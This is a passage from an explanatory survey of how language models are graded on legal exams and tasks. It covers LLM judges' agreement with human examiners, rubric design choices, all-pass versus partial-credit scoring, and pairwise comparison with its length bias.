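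Both results are uncertain. Each reviewer had marked only about nine of the model-written solutions, so a judge as good as the reviewers could easily have failed. The pass is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of reviewers the judge beat runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues tried five other judges, and all of them also did worse on the model-written solutions. But each ranked the twelve systems much as GPT-5.4-mini did, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, so the order of the systems is better supported than any single mark.

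Chlapanis and colleagues validated GPT-4.1-mini as a judge for ranking models. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures whether two graders agree on which of two models is better and how certain that difference is. The judge scored 0.86 when its prompt included passages that lawyers had highlighted in the reference answers, and 0.72 without them. The two lawyers scored 0.85 against each other. The comparison favours the judge a little, because it was scored against the lawyers' combined marks. The result also rests on only six models, and a judge could rank every pair of models correctly while misjudging many individual answers.

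In Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4 percent of criteria, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4 percent. These figures are not comparable because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. If the attorneys' errors were independent and equally frequent, a fourth attorney would agree with the majority on about 89 percent of criteria. The judge is therefore probably close to an attorney's level, but these figures don't support Drozdov and colleagues' conclusion that it exceeds the human baseline.

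Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 over two other judges with nearly the same agreement because its errors were more evenly balanced. It wrongly accepted 5.6 percent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 7.0 percent, while the other two wrongly rejected about 10 percent. Under the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule, one wrong rejection fails a correct answer. GPT-5.4 rejected about one in ten of the criteria the attorneys accepted. If these rejections occurred at random, a fully correct answer with nine criteria would pass only about 37 percent of the time. But GPT-5.4 and the attorneys' majority reached the same overall verdict on 39 of 45 answers, so the errors probably cluster in a few answers.

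Pires and colleagues compared the four judges in Magis-Bench only with each other. The judges ranked the 23 models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. Pires and colleagues concede that the judges could agree and still be wrong, because they may all reward formality or miss the same subtle errors. Pires and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it write answers, which the judges scored at an average of 9.96 out of 10. This shows that the judges recognise answers that follow the rubric, but answers with plausible legal mistakes would be a harder test.

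### A good correlation with marks that are too high

The two examiners whose marks differed by exactly three points would rank the solutions identically, so a leaderboard would show the same order whichever of them marked it. The difference would matter in an exam with a pass mark of 4, because the weakest solution would fail with 2 points from one examiner and pass with 5 from the other.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such an error can be. Three models wrote judgments for the exam for Poland's appeal board, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The table shows the total score out of 100 and the part of it, out of 30, for the use of legal provisions.

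| Model | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, provisions | GPT-4o, provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and must make no cardinal errors, mistakes so serious that a single one means failure. All three judgments scored below 50 and contained cardinal errors. Bielik, a Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, and GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case did not raise. GPT-4o still gave all three judgments comfortable passing marks, and its marks narrowed the gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik from 29 points to three.

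The committee's totals and GPT-4o's correlate at 0.80, higher than the 0.76 in BenGER. Three judgments are far too few for this correlation to be informative, but they illustrate how little we can learn from a correlation about how high or low the marks are.

The experiment covers one case and one older grader, so it doesn't show how often current graders make such mistakes. The committee also seems to have known that models wrote the judgments, which could have made it stricter, but citing an article that does not exist is an error however strict the grader is. The committee members admitted that the judgments had at first looked sound to them too, so a polished style can also mislead experts who read quickly.

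According to Nagl, the check of the LLM judge in OAB-Bench, the Brazilian bar exam benchmark, used scripts from three candidates, all of whom had passed. Such a sample can't show whether the judge would recognise a failing script, so a validation sample should include failing answers too.

Graders' strictness also matters when different graders mark the models and the people, as in the Greek bar exam. Soft pairwise accuracy does not test whether GPT-4.1-mini is as strict as the official examiners. In Magis-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave its own answers an average of 7.43, while GPT-5.1 gave them 6.45. This was mostly general leniency, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most generous judge for 19 of the 23 models. The rankings hardly changed between judges, but with a pass mark of 7, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have passed under its own grading and failed under GPT-5.1's.

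People can also manipulate LLM judges into giving an answer a higher mark than it deserves.

### Twenty-six judges and a strict examiner

Even a model that grades at the right level overall can miss a legitimate disagreement between examiners. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions to three examiners and 26 language models. For each answer, the examiners and models received the same question, reference answer and official grading rule.

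The grading rule scores both the result and the quality of the reasoning. In the translation in *NitiBench+*, a correct result earns at most 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. A wrong result with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points, so the rule gives reasoning more weight than many benchmarks do. However, it does not specify how to classify reasoning that omits a decisive provision.

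That gap affected three answers to a question about a company director's authority. The candidates reached the correct result but cited only section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code. The case depended on section 1023/1, the exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

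None of the 26 models consistently applied the strict examiner's reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with an average of 2.33 points on the three answers. Three models averaged between 3 and 5 points, and the other 22 averaged at least 5, which put them in or near the majority's range, though some were less generous than the majority. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the three judges that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely, all identified the missing section in each answer and still gave between 5.5 and 7 points.

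Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for any number of graders, was 0.77 for those three judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners, so the judges agreed more almost entirely because they treated one gap in the rule similarly. The examiners' 0.36 is imprecise because there were so few answers, and its confidence interval runs from -0.09 to 0.71.

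Developers usually choose the judge model that agrees best with the examiners' average. This reinforces this pattern, because they will reject a model that shares the minority's view. *NitiBench+* also puts the official rule in its judge's prompt, so the same gap could affect its scores.

A model also doesn't need much legal ability to agree with the majority when judging, at least when it has a reference answer. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, as had 42 students. Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest of the eight, with 8 out of 30, but was the most typical of the judges that sided with the majority. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern. Nagl cites evidence that judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves.

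Both views of the three Thai answers are defensible. The majority rewarded candidates who understood the situation and reached the right result, while the strict examiner rewarded a result only if the candidate gave the provision that justifies it, a standard closer to what doctrinal skill requires. A model judge that follows the Thai majority would give most of the points to correct answers that omit the governing article, and Liao found that such answers are common. A benchmark that relies on this judge could therefore overstate the models' doctrinal skill, even though the judge's marks agree well with those of most examiners.

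## How does the choice of rubric change the verdict on a model?

The Thai examiners disagreed about three answers because their grading rule didn't specify how much an answer should lose for omitting the decisive section. Rubric writers have to settle many questions like this, and each decision can change a model's score even though its answers stay the same. Nagl's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, describes the main choices.

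### What earns a point

Suppose a rubric for Clara's case awards five points for concluding that Clara must pay. A student who reads "provoked" narrowly gets all five, as does someone who guesses that answer, but a student who reads it broadly gets none, however good the argument. If the rubric instead awards the five points for defining provocation and applying the definition to Jonas's step backwards, both students can earn them and the guesser can't. Nagl recommends the second rubric because giving credit for bare results rewards guessing and penalises defensible alternatives.

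Liao's criminal-law results from Taiwan would change if models had to give the governing article as well as the right option to earn a point. The four models would stay in the same order, but Gemma would go from nearly level with Qwen to less than half of Qwen's score.

A criterion can be a yes-or-no question or have several levels. Graders agree more often on yes-or-no questions, but Nagl points out that this is partly because such questions discard information. Two examiners who would give the discussion of provocation 6 and 9 points out of 10 may both answer yes when asked whether it is adequate. A barely adequate discussion then scores the same as an excellent one. Nagl's compromise is to ask a few yes-or-no questions about each step. For example, a grader might be asked whether the answer defines provocation, whether it mentions that Jonas was making room for somebody, and whether it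 deals with the meat case.

Whoever writes the rubric must also decide how many points each step is worth and whether good form earns any. Some German examiners attach every point to a step of the expected solution. Others reserve a share for structure, opinion style and language, and Nagl cites a proposal to set this share at 15 to 25 percent. Some schemes also leave a pool of points for the grader's overall impression. Nagl rejects an unrestricted pool because no second grader could check it, but would accept a pool of up to a tenth of the points if the grader gives written reasons.

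Giving many points for form makes an exam easier to pass. If the pass mark is 50 out of 100 and form is worth 25 points, a solution with full marks for form needs only a third of the 75 points for legal substance. If all 100 points were for substance, it would need half. This probably favours language models, which write orderly prose more reliably than they find the right legal rule.

Fatal errors fit poorly into a rubric that adds up points. If a rubric gives 5 points out of 100 for citing law that exists, an answer that cites an invented article loses only 5 points. The Polish examining committee, however, failed judgments for single mistakes that were similarly serious. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance and penalizing them with a fixed deduction or a lower grade. But examiners disagree about which errors count as fatal, and nobody has tested whether such a rule would have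 made GPT-4o fail the Polish judgments.

### Who writes the rubric

Experts' rubrics take a long time to write. According to Nagl, each item of PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, took about three hours of expert time, including the rubric. For the Korean bar exam benchmark, a language model saved some of this time by deriving rubrics from experts' solutions, and attorneys reviewed 27 percent of the rubrics. In the comparisons that Nagl found, generated rubrics did worse than experts' own, but the models that wrote them had no reference solution.

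Even a good reference solution shows only how to solve the case, not how many points each step deserves, what a candidate can manage under exam conditions, or which other solutions are equally good. Nagl therefore lets a model draft a rubric only if the examiner reviews and adopts it before grading begins. If the examiner finds a defect later, every script needs regrading on the corrected criteria. Nagl also wants ordinary software to add up the points, because language models make mistakes when adding.

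Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, conclude that point schemes make the marking of German law exams more objective. Nagl reports their figures for a mock exam in public law, where the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 points in another group that had one. A rubric can thus nearly halve the disagreement, but a gap of almost three points on the 18-point scale can still decide whether a candidate passes.

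### General and task-specific guidance

A general rubric applies the same criteria, such as "correct use of the law", to every task. A task-specific rubric lists what an answer to one particular case should contain. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested how much task-specific rubrics and sample solutions help models to grade. They gave 27 models the 16 scripts from Strecker and colleagues' mock exam on a city's ban on feeding pigeons, and 71 take-home answers to a criminal case. The models graded each answer with minimal instructions, with a task-specific rubric, with a sample solution, and with both the rubric and the sample solution.

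The table shows how closely five models agree with the human marks, measured by weighted kappa. The first figure in each cell is for criminal law and the second for public law.

| Grading model | Minimal instructions | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
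| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.36 |

The rubric improved GPT-5's grading more than the sample solution did, and having both improved it most. With both, GPT-5 agreed with the instructor in public law as closely as human assistants who had the rubric did (0.91). Of the 27 models, 25 improved with both in public law and 23 in criminal law.

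GPT-5.1 is the exception. It was the best grader in public law with minimal instructions, but it was far behind GPT-5 with full guidance. The reason is unclear. The model may have become much stricter or more lenient when it had a rubric, which would lower a weighted kappa even if it still ranked the scripts in the right order. A benchmark that made the seemingly routine update from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 as its judge could get very different marks from the same rubric.

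Small differences in the table mean little because each subject has only one case, and with 16 scripts even random marks can produce a fairly high kappa. In Al Zubaer and colleagues' random baseline for public law, kappa averaged 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.37.

The high agreement in public law can also be explained by who wrote the rubric. The instructor who set the exam wrote it and used it to give the reference marks. The rubric therefore tells the model how many points this instructor gives for each step, which improves its agreement with the instructor even if another instructor would have weighted the steps differently. In criminal law, research assistants marked the scripts using the sample solution, and a legal expert later wrote the rubric from the instructor's guidance. Al Zubaer and colleagues concede that this rubric may not reflect the weights the instructor intended.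 That could explain part of the lower agreement, though the criminal solutions were also more than four times as long and the case was more open-ended.

American exams give a similar result. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had a model regrade final exams in four subjects from leading US law schools. According to Nagl, the model was GPT-5 and it regraded 205 students' scripts. The correlation between the model's marks and the professors' ranged across exams from 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric, and from 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Having the model score each element of the rubric separately did not improve agreement further.

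A high correlation between a model's marks and one professor's doesn't show whose marks are better. When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest discrepancies, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model. On the one question that a professor regraded, the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eric Posner, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that every exam probably has a range of reasonable grades. He adds that a more structured rubric brings the model closer to a particular professor's approach, but leaves less room for judgment when a student writes something unexpected.

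Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Artificial Lawyer that law professors had written both the exams and the rubrics (*AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors*, 2025). The model therefore showed that it could apply a professor's standard, but not that it could decide what a good answer must contain, which is arguably harder.

General criteria can also work if the grader has a reference answer. BenGER's judge applies the same ten criteria to every case but also sees an expert's solution, and it agreed with the human reviewers about as well as another reviewer would. General criteria do badly without any task-specific material. Nagl cites a test by Enguehard and colleagues in which a judge was given a general criterion of correctness, and its scores correlated with those of legal experts at only 0.02 to 0.08. Apparently a grader needs some account of the right answer,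 which can be a reference answer instead of a task-specific rubric.

Benchmarks that use several graders also need a way to combine their marks. LEXam uses the lowest of three. Al Zubaer and colleagues found that the median worked best for three large open-weight grading models with full guidance, raising agreement in public law to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three alone. For three smaller models, the lowest mark worked best. Using the lowest mark corrects for generous graders, but it also means the harshest grader sets the score, so it can help with one group of grading models and hurt with another.

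### When a good answer makes half the rubric irrelevant

German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, consistently argued answer wrong. According to Nagl, if a candidate challenges a mark, a court fully reviews whether the examiner treated a defensible answer as an error. It reviews the examiner's judgment of how persuasive the argument was only within narrow limits.

Even an examiner who accepts this rule has to decide how to count the points. Suppose question A in Clara's case, whether Jonas provoked the dog, is worth 4 points. The examiner adds question B, worth 6 points, which asks how much of the doctor's bill Clara must pay and whether Jonas's carelessness reduces that amount. The second student argues well that Jonas did provoke the dog and gets all 4 points for A. Clara then owes nothing, so B doesn't arise.

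If the examiner divides the student's 4 points by the full 10, the student gets 40 percent and fails under a pass mark of 50. Dividing by the 4 points available on this route gives 100 percent. Nagl, who uses the same numbers for an abstract case, finds both results unsatisfactory. The first penalises a lawful solution for leaving out steps it did not need, and the second gives full marks for less work.

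The choice of denominator also affects a benchmark's averages. A model that takes the short route in one case out of five and otherwise earns full marks would average 88 percent with the first denominator and 100 percent with the second. Another model with the same legal ability that always follows the reference solution would average 100 percent with either. The first denominator would therefore rank the two models by how often they follow the reference solution.

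Nagl's solution is to write a separate path for each foreseeable alternative, with its own steps, so that students on any path have a fair chance to earn the same total. On the second student's path, the examiner might give the 6 points for dealing with the meat case and answering the best arguments for the narrow reading. The task can also require an auxiliary opinion, in which candidates work through B in case they are wrong about A, so both students have to answer B.

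No one who writes a rubric will foresee every route to a good answer. German law treats the point scheme as an aid, not a binding rule, so a human examiner can depart from it. An LLM judge needs an instruction that allows it to do the same, or a way to pass the answer to a person. The University of Passau plans to use AI to flag scripts that depart especially far from the model solution, the point scheme or other candidates' work, according to its *FAQ zur KI*. This could find good answers that were overlooked, but it will also flag many bad ones.

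BenGER's judge is instructed to credit defensible alternatives, but Nagl and colleagues report that where its grading differed from the human reviewers', the differences mostly concerned presentation and results that a solution had reached by a different route from the reference. Nagl's survey found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested with planted alternatives. Researchers could easily build such a test by having an expert rewrite a strong solution to reach the opposite defensible result, then checking whether the score falls.

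### When one mistake leads to another

The student who mistakenly believes that only owners can be liable decides that Clara's sister is the keeper, correctly shows that Jonas did not provoke the dog, and concludes that the sister must pay. Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for identifying the keeper, 4 for provocation and 2 for the result.

The student loses the first 4 points and earns the next 4. The last 2 depend on the standard the grader uses. "The sister must pay" is wrong according to the reference solution, so a grader who follows it fails the student with 4 out of 10. But it is the only conclusion consistent with the student's own earlier decision, so a grader who checks for consistency passes the student with 6.

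According to Nagl, German courts do not let an examiner penalise the same error twice, but they let the examiner decide how much weight a follow-on error carries. A new mistake in a later step counts separately. If the student had also overlooked that Jonas trod on the tail by accident, they could have lost points for provocation, because that mistake is unrelated to who the keeper is.

A yes-or-no criterion such as "concludes that Clara must pay" makes it easy to deduct points twice for one mistake. To avoid this, the judge has to read the whole solution and recognize when the conclusion is wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Nagl found no tests of this ability either. If the judge lacks it, the benchmark will underrate models that make one early mistake and then reason well, compared with models that make small mistakes throughout.

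### Every criterion or a share of the points

After a grader has checked all the criteria, partial-credit scoring rates an answer by the share of points it earns. All-pass scoring counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion.

Suppose a model meets each of nine criteria 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its average score is 90 percent with partial credit, but about 39 percent (0.9⁹) with all-pass scoring, which counts only answers that meet all nine criteria. If the model improves to 95 percent on each criterion, its partial-credit score rises by 5 points and its all-pass score rises by 24, to 63 percent.

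The all-pass score also depends on the number of criteria. A model that meets each criterion 90 percent of the time would get 53 percent of answers fully right with six criteria and 25 percent with thirteen. Splitting "applies the definition of provocation to the facts" into three requirements will usually lower the all-pass score without making the question harder.

Drozdov and colleagues report that models in Legal Research Bench got 41.8 percent of questions fully right when the rubric had six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2 percent when it had thirteen or more. Questions with long rubrics may also be harder, so the number of criteria probably explains only part of the gap.

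A model's mistakes on different criteria are not independent. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4 percent of the available points. If each answer had nine criteria and mistakes were independent, about 24 percent of its answers would have met them all. In fact, 42.9 percent met every criterion and also passed the source check. Differences in rubric length explain some of the gap, but the model's omissions must also have clustered in certain answers. This is better for users than the same number of omissions spread evenly, because more answers are complete.

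Eight of the benchmark's thirteen models rank differently under the two rules. The table shows the top nine under all-pass scoring. The four models not shown have the same rank under both rules.

| Model | All-pass score | Place | Partial credit | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 1 | 85.4% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 2 | 83.4% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 3 | 85.6% | 1 |
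| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 4 | 82.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 5 | 83.2% | 4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 6 | 80.1% | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 7 | 76.8% | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 8 | 78.4% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 9 | 80.9% | 6 |

Most of these changes are trivial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first under partial credit by 0.2 points, with a standard error of about one point for each model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4.1-point lead over GLM-5.1 under partial credit is hard to attribute to chance, but GLM-5.1's lead under all-pass scoring could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek apparently covers more of the required points but seldom gives a complete answer.

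Drozdov and colleagues defend all-pass scoring by arguing that a single missed exception or outdated rule can change a legal conclusion. The attorneys who wrote the rubrics judged each criterion necessary for a correct answer. Partial credit can also hide a fundamental mistake. If the central conclusion is worth 3 points and eight other criteria are worth 1 point each, an answer with the wrong conclusion can still earn 8 of 11 points, or 73 percent.

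The attorneys gave their criteria weights of 1, 2 or 3, so they evidently considered some omissions more serious than others. Answers missed at least one 3-point criterion in 29.5 percent of runs and missed only less important criteria in about 39 percent. Drozdov and colleagues note that many of the less important criteria still require something substantial, such as a particular statute or controlling decision. Even so, a lawyer who has to add a missing statute is better off than one who has received the wrong advice.

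A third rule could require only the 3-point criteria. About 70 percent of the thirteen models' answers would pass it, before any check of the sources. The same answers score 79 percent on average with partial credit and 27 percent with all-pass scoring.

The best scoring rule depends on how someone will use the answer. All-pass scoring suits a person who will rely on the answer without checking it. Partial credit is more informative for a lawyer who will review the draft, particularly if the benchmark also reports which criteria the model missed. Partial-credit scores are also less sensitive to how finely the rubric divides the criteria and to a single mistake by the grader. Professional exams, such as the Uniform Bar Exam, generally give partial credit.

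All-pass scoring also fits poorly with the German rules. It makes the protection against double counting pointless, because the first error already fails the answer, and it fails any defensible alternative answer that the rubric's author did not anticipate. Legal Research Bench avoids much of this problem because it includes only questions on which attorneys could agree.

### Same ranking, different verdict

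Model rankings often change little when the rubric changes. In Legal Research Bench, the rankings under all-pass scoring and partial credit correlate at 0.94, although eight models change position. The strongest evidence comes from BenGER, where the ranking stayed the same when Nagl and colleagues dropped the points for form and counted only the seven criteria tied to the steps of a case solution. Some adjacent models were only 0.1 or 0.2 points apart, so even a small difference in how well they handled form could have reversed their order.

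A likely reason is that systems that do well on one criterion also do well on the others. If one model beats another on issue spotting, legal knowledge and subsumption, it will rank higher however an examiner weights the three. The weights can change the ranking only when models have different strengths, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 seem to.

But BenGER's check was mild, because it removed only the 10 points for form and kept the reference solutions, the judge and the 20 points for the correct result. Dropping the points for the result would be a better test of whether BenGER rewards reasoning. Using a second expert's reference solutions would show how much the ranking depends on one person's view of each case.

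Claims about competence depend much more on how strictly answers are graded than rankings do. If BenGER's judge had given every solution five more points, the ranking would have stayed the same, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have passed about two-thirds of the journal cases instead of 50 percent, assuming its scores roughly follow a bell curve. That difference matters to a reader who wants to know whether the model can pass a German law exam, but not to one deciding which model to buy.

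BenGER's points translate into a grade with an established meaning, because German law defines the pass mark and thousands of candidates have been graded against it. Legal Research Bench scores have no such reference point, because nobody has reported how lawyers would score under its rules.

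## Do experts reach a different verdict when they compare answers instead of scoring them?

An examiner who reads two answers and picks the better one doesn't need a rubric. In Clara's case, nobody would have to decide in advance how many points the definition of provocation is worth, or foresee the second student's argument. This method, called pairwise comparison, builds on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 finding that people judge which of two things is greater more reliably than they put a number on one of them.

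In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared answers and scored them with rubrics on the same set of legal tasks. The comparisons matched the intended order of the answers much better than the rubric scores did, but much of that agreement may come from a preference for longer answers.

### BigLaw Bench and its rubrics

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. According to *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), Harvey's lawyers derived the tasks from time entries, the short descriptions of work that law firms use to bill clients. One task is to draft an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a merger agreement and closing the deal. Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the study, gives the example of picking out the most important facts from a deposition transcript,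 a record of sworn testimony.

Each task has its own rubric, which awards points for what the answer must contain and deducts them for faults such as invented material, irrelevance or the wrong length. The score is the net total divided by the positive points available. An answer that earns 16 of 20 points and loses 3 for an invented source scores 13/20, or 65 percent. Harvey interprets the score as the share of a lawyer-quality product that the model has completed. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' scores rose from about 60 percent in GPT-4o's generation to about 90 percent in GPT-5's.

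### Three levels of quality

Yang and colleagues chose 30 of the tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality. They prompted the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. This gave them an intended ranking of the answers that did not depend on either grading method.

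Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one at each level, and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or chose the better answer in each pair, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

The first measure of success is the share of individual judgments that match the intended order. With rubrics, the answer a lawyer gave more points counts as that lawyer's choice, and a tie counts as half a success. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

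The second measure is the rank correlation between the intended order of the levels and the order found by pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task. For rubrics, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each level from its wins and losses. If two levels have strengths a and b, the first beats the second with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so a level that is stronger by 0.7 wins about 67 percent of the time. With three levels, the rank correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and -1 if the order is reversed, and it averages 0 for random orders.

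| Result | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where "good" ranks above "intermediate" after pooling | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranks above "good" after pooling | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranks above "intermediate" after pooling | 97% | 57% |
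| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

### How weak judgments add up

The two rank correlations look much further apart than the two success rates because pooling magnifies a small advantage. Each pair of levels on each task received 17 choices on average. If each lawyer independently chooses correctly 66.9 percent of the time, the majority of 17 lawyers is right about 93 percent of the time. If each is right only 54.2 percent of the time, the majority is right about 64 percent of the time. A 13-point gap between individual judgments thus becomes a 29-point gap between majorities. Averaging rubric scores isn't the same as taking a majority vote, but it has a similar effect, and these predictions are fairly close to the shares in the table.

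A larger panel would push the rank correlation for comparisons towards 1 without making any lawyer a better judge. More rubric scores would help only if the intended better answers score higher on the rubric on average. The 0.908 correlation therefore describes a panel of about 17 lawyers. For a firm that plans to ask one lawyer which of two drafts is better, the 66.9 percent figure is more relevant. It means that a lawyer's choice went against the intended order about one time in three.

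### Better or just longer?

Those choices were mistakes only if the intended order is right, and an answer written to a prompt asking for excellence might still misstate a rule. Yang and colleagues reply that a lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work. Real drafts are also often strong in one respect and weak in another, but the prompt raised or lowered all six together. When the researchers mixed the levels within an answer, comparison kept a similar advantage over scoring, but only GPT-5.4 judged those answers.

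Length is a more serious problem, because the intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. "Excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. Lawyers may simply like longer documents. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students generally preferred the wordier of two versions of a legal document.

To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. The "excellent" answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one so that it was now the longer of the two, by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers' preference for the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent, so they now chose the supposedly weaker answer more often.

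If length helped the "excellent" answer at first as much as it hurt it later, then length accounts for half of the drop, or 13.3 points. That is about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 44 to 94 percent.

Yang and colleagues caution that the two-thirds figure does not necessarily show bias. A longer answer may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and the rewritten answers may have improved in substance as well as become longer. They also found no sign that lawyers preferred the longer answer more strongly when the difference in length was greater. This does not rule out bias, because the lawyers may have favoured whichever answer looked longer, regardless of how much longer it was.

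If the two answers were equally long, the lawyers' success rate would be 57.0 percent by the same calculation, close to the 54.2 percent for rubrics. The two figures come from different samples, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Still, setting length aside, comparison's advantage over rubrics in detecting quality could be much smaller than the main results suggest.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice were the least likely to choose the answer intended to be better. They chose it 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for those with four to seven years. They may have been worse judges of these answers, or less impressed by length. This group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may also be partly chance.

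The confounding with length also makes it hard to evaluate LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended better answer in 89.0 percent of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers. But a program that only counted words would have scored 99.3 percent, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work.

### Were the rubrics suited to the job?

Harvey wrote its rubrics to check whether an answer does what the task requires, so they may be poor at distinguishing excellent answers from good ones. When Yang and colleagues compared answers at different levels on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. One rubric, for a question about which form a company must file for a contested shareholder vote, has only two criteria. If all three answers meet both, they should get the same score, however much their explanations differ.

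Yang and colleagues respond that the rubrics cover most of what they varied. Of the 84 items in five rubrics, 67 matched one of the six dimensions. But most of those 67 concerned completeness, and the researchers concede that other rubrics might do better. Their results show that these rubrics ranked these answers poorly, but don't establish that rubrics in general do, since professors' rubrics helped GPT-5 reproduce the professors' exam marks.

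When scoring with the rubric, GPT-5.4 gave "intermediate" answers an average of 9.4 positive points and "excellent" ones 10.3, but it deducted 1.9 points from the "intermediate" answers and 3.0 from the "excellent" ones, so the net scores were almost the same. GPT-5.4 may have penalised harmless material, or the longer answers may have contained more errors and padding. If they did, part of the rubric's apparent failure would be a correct verdict. The deductions can't explain much of the lawyers' results, though, since removing them hardly changed the order of the lawyers' scores.

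### Professors choose between AI and their colleagues

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind Stanford study, led by Julian Nyarko, in which the answers were short and some were written by people. The researchers recruited 16 contract law professors who taught from the same casebook, and chose 40 questions from those the professors thought students might ask after class. One was whether the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz can still claim a promised $10,000 prize if the person who offered it shouts "I revoke" through a megaphone when the swimmers are halfway.

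Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. In 2,918 comparisons, the professors then chose which of two anonymous answers they would rather give to a student. Some comparisons were between two AI answers. When the choice was between an AI answer and a professor's, they preferred Gemini's answer 75.9 percent of the time and NotebookLM's 74.8 percent.

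Individual professors won between 3 and 51 percent of their comparisons with the AI systems, so the best professor did about as well as the AI. When judging, every professor preferred the AI answers overall. They also flagged an average of 3.5 percent of AI answers and 12.1 percent of professors' answers as likely to harm a student's learning, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1 to almost 40 percent.

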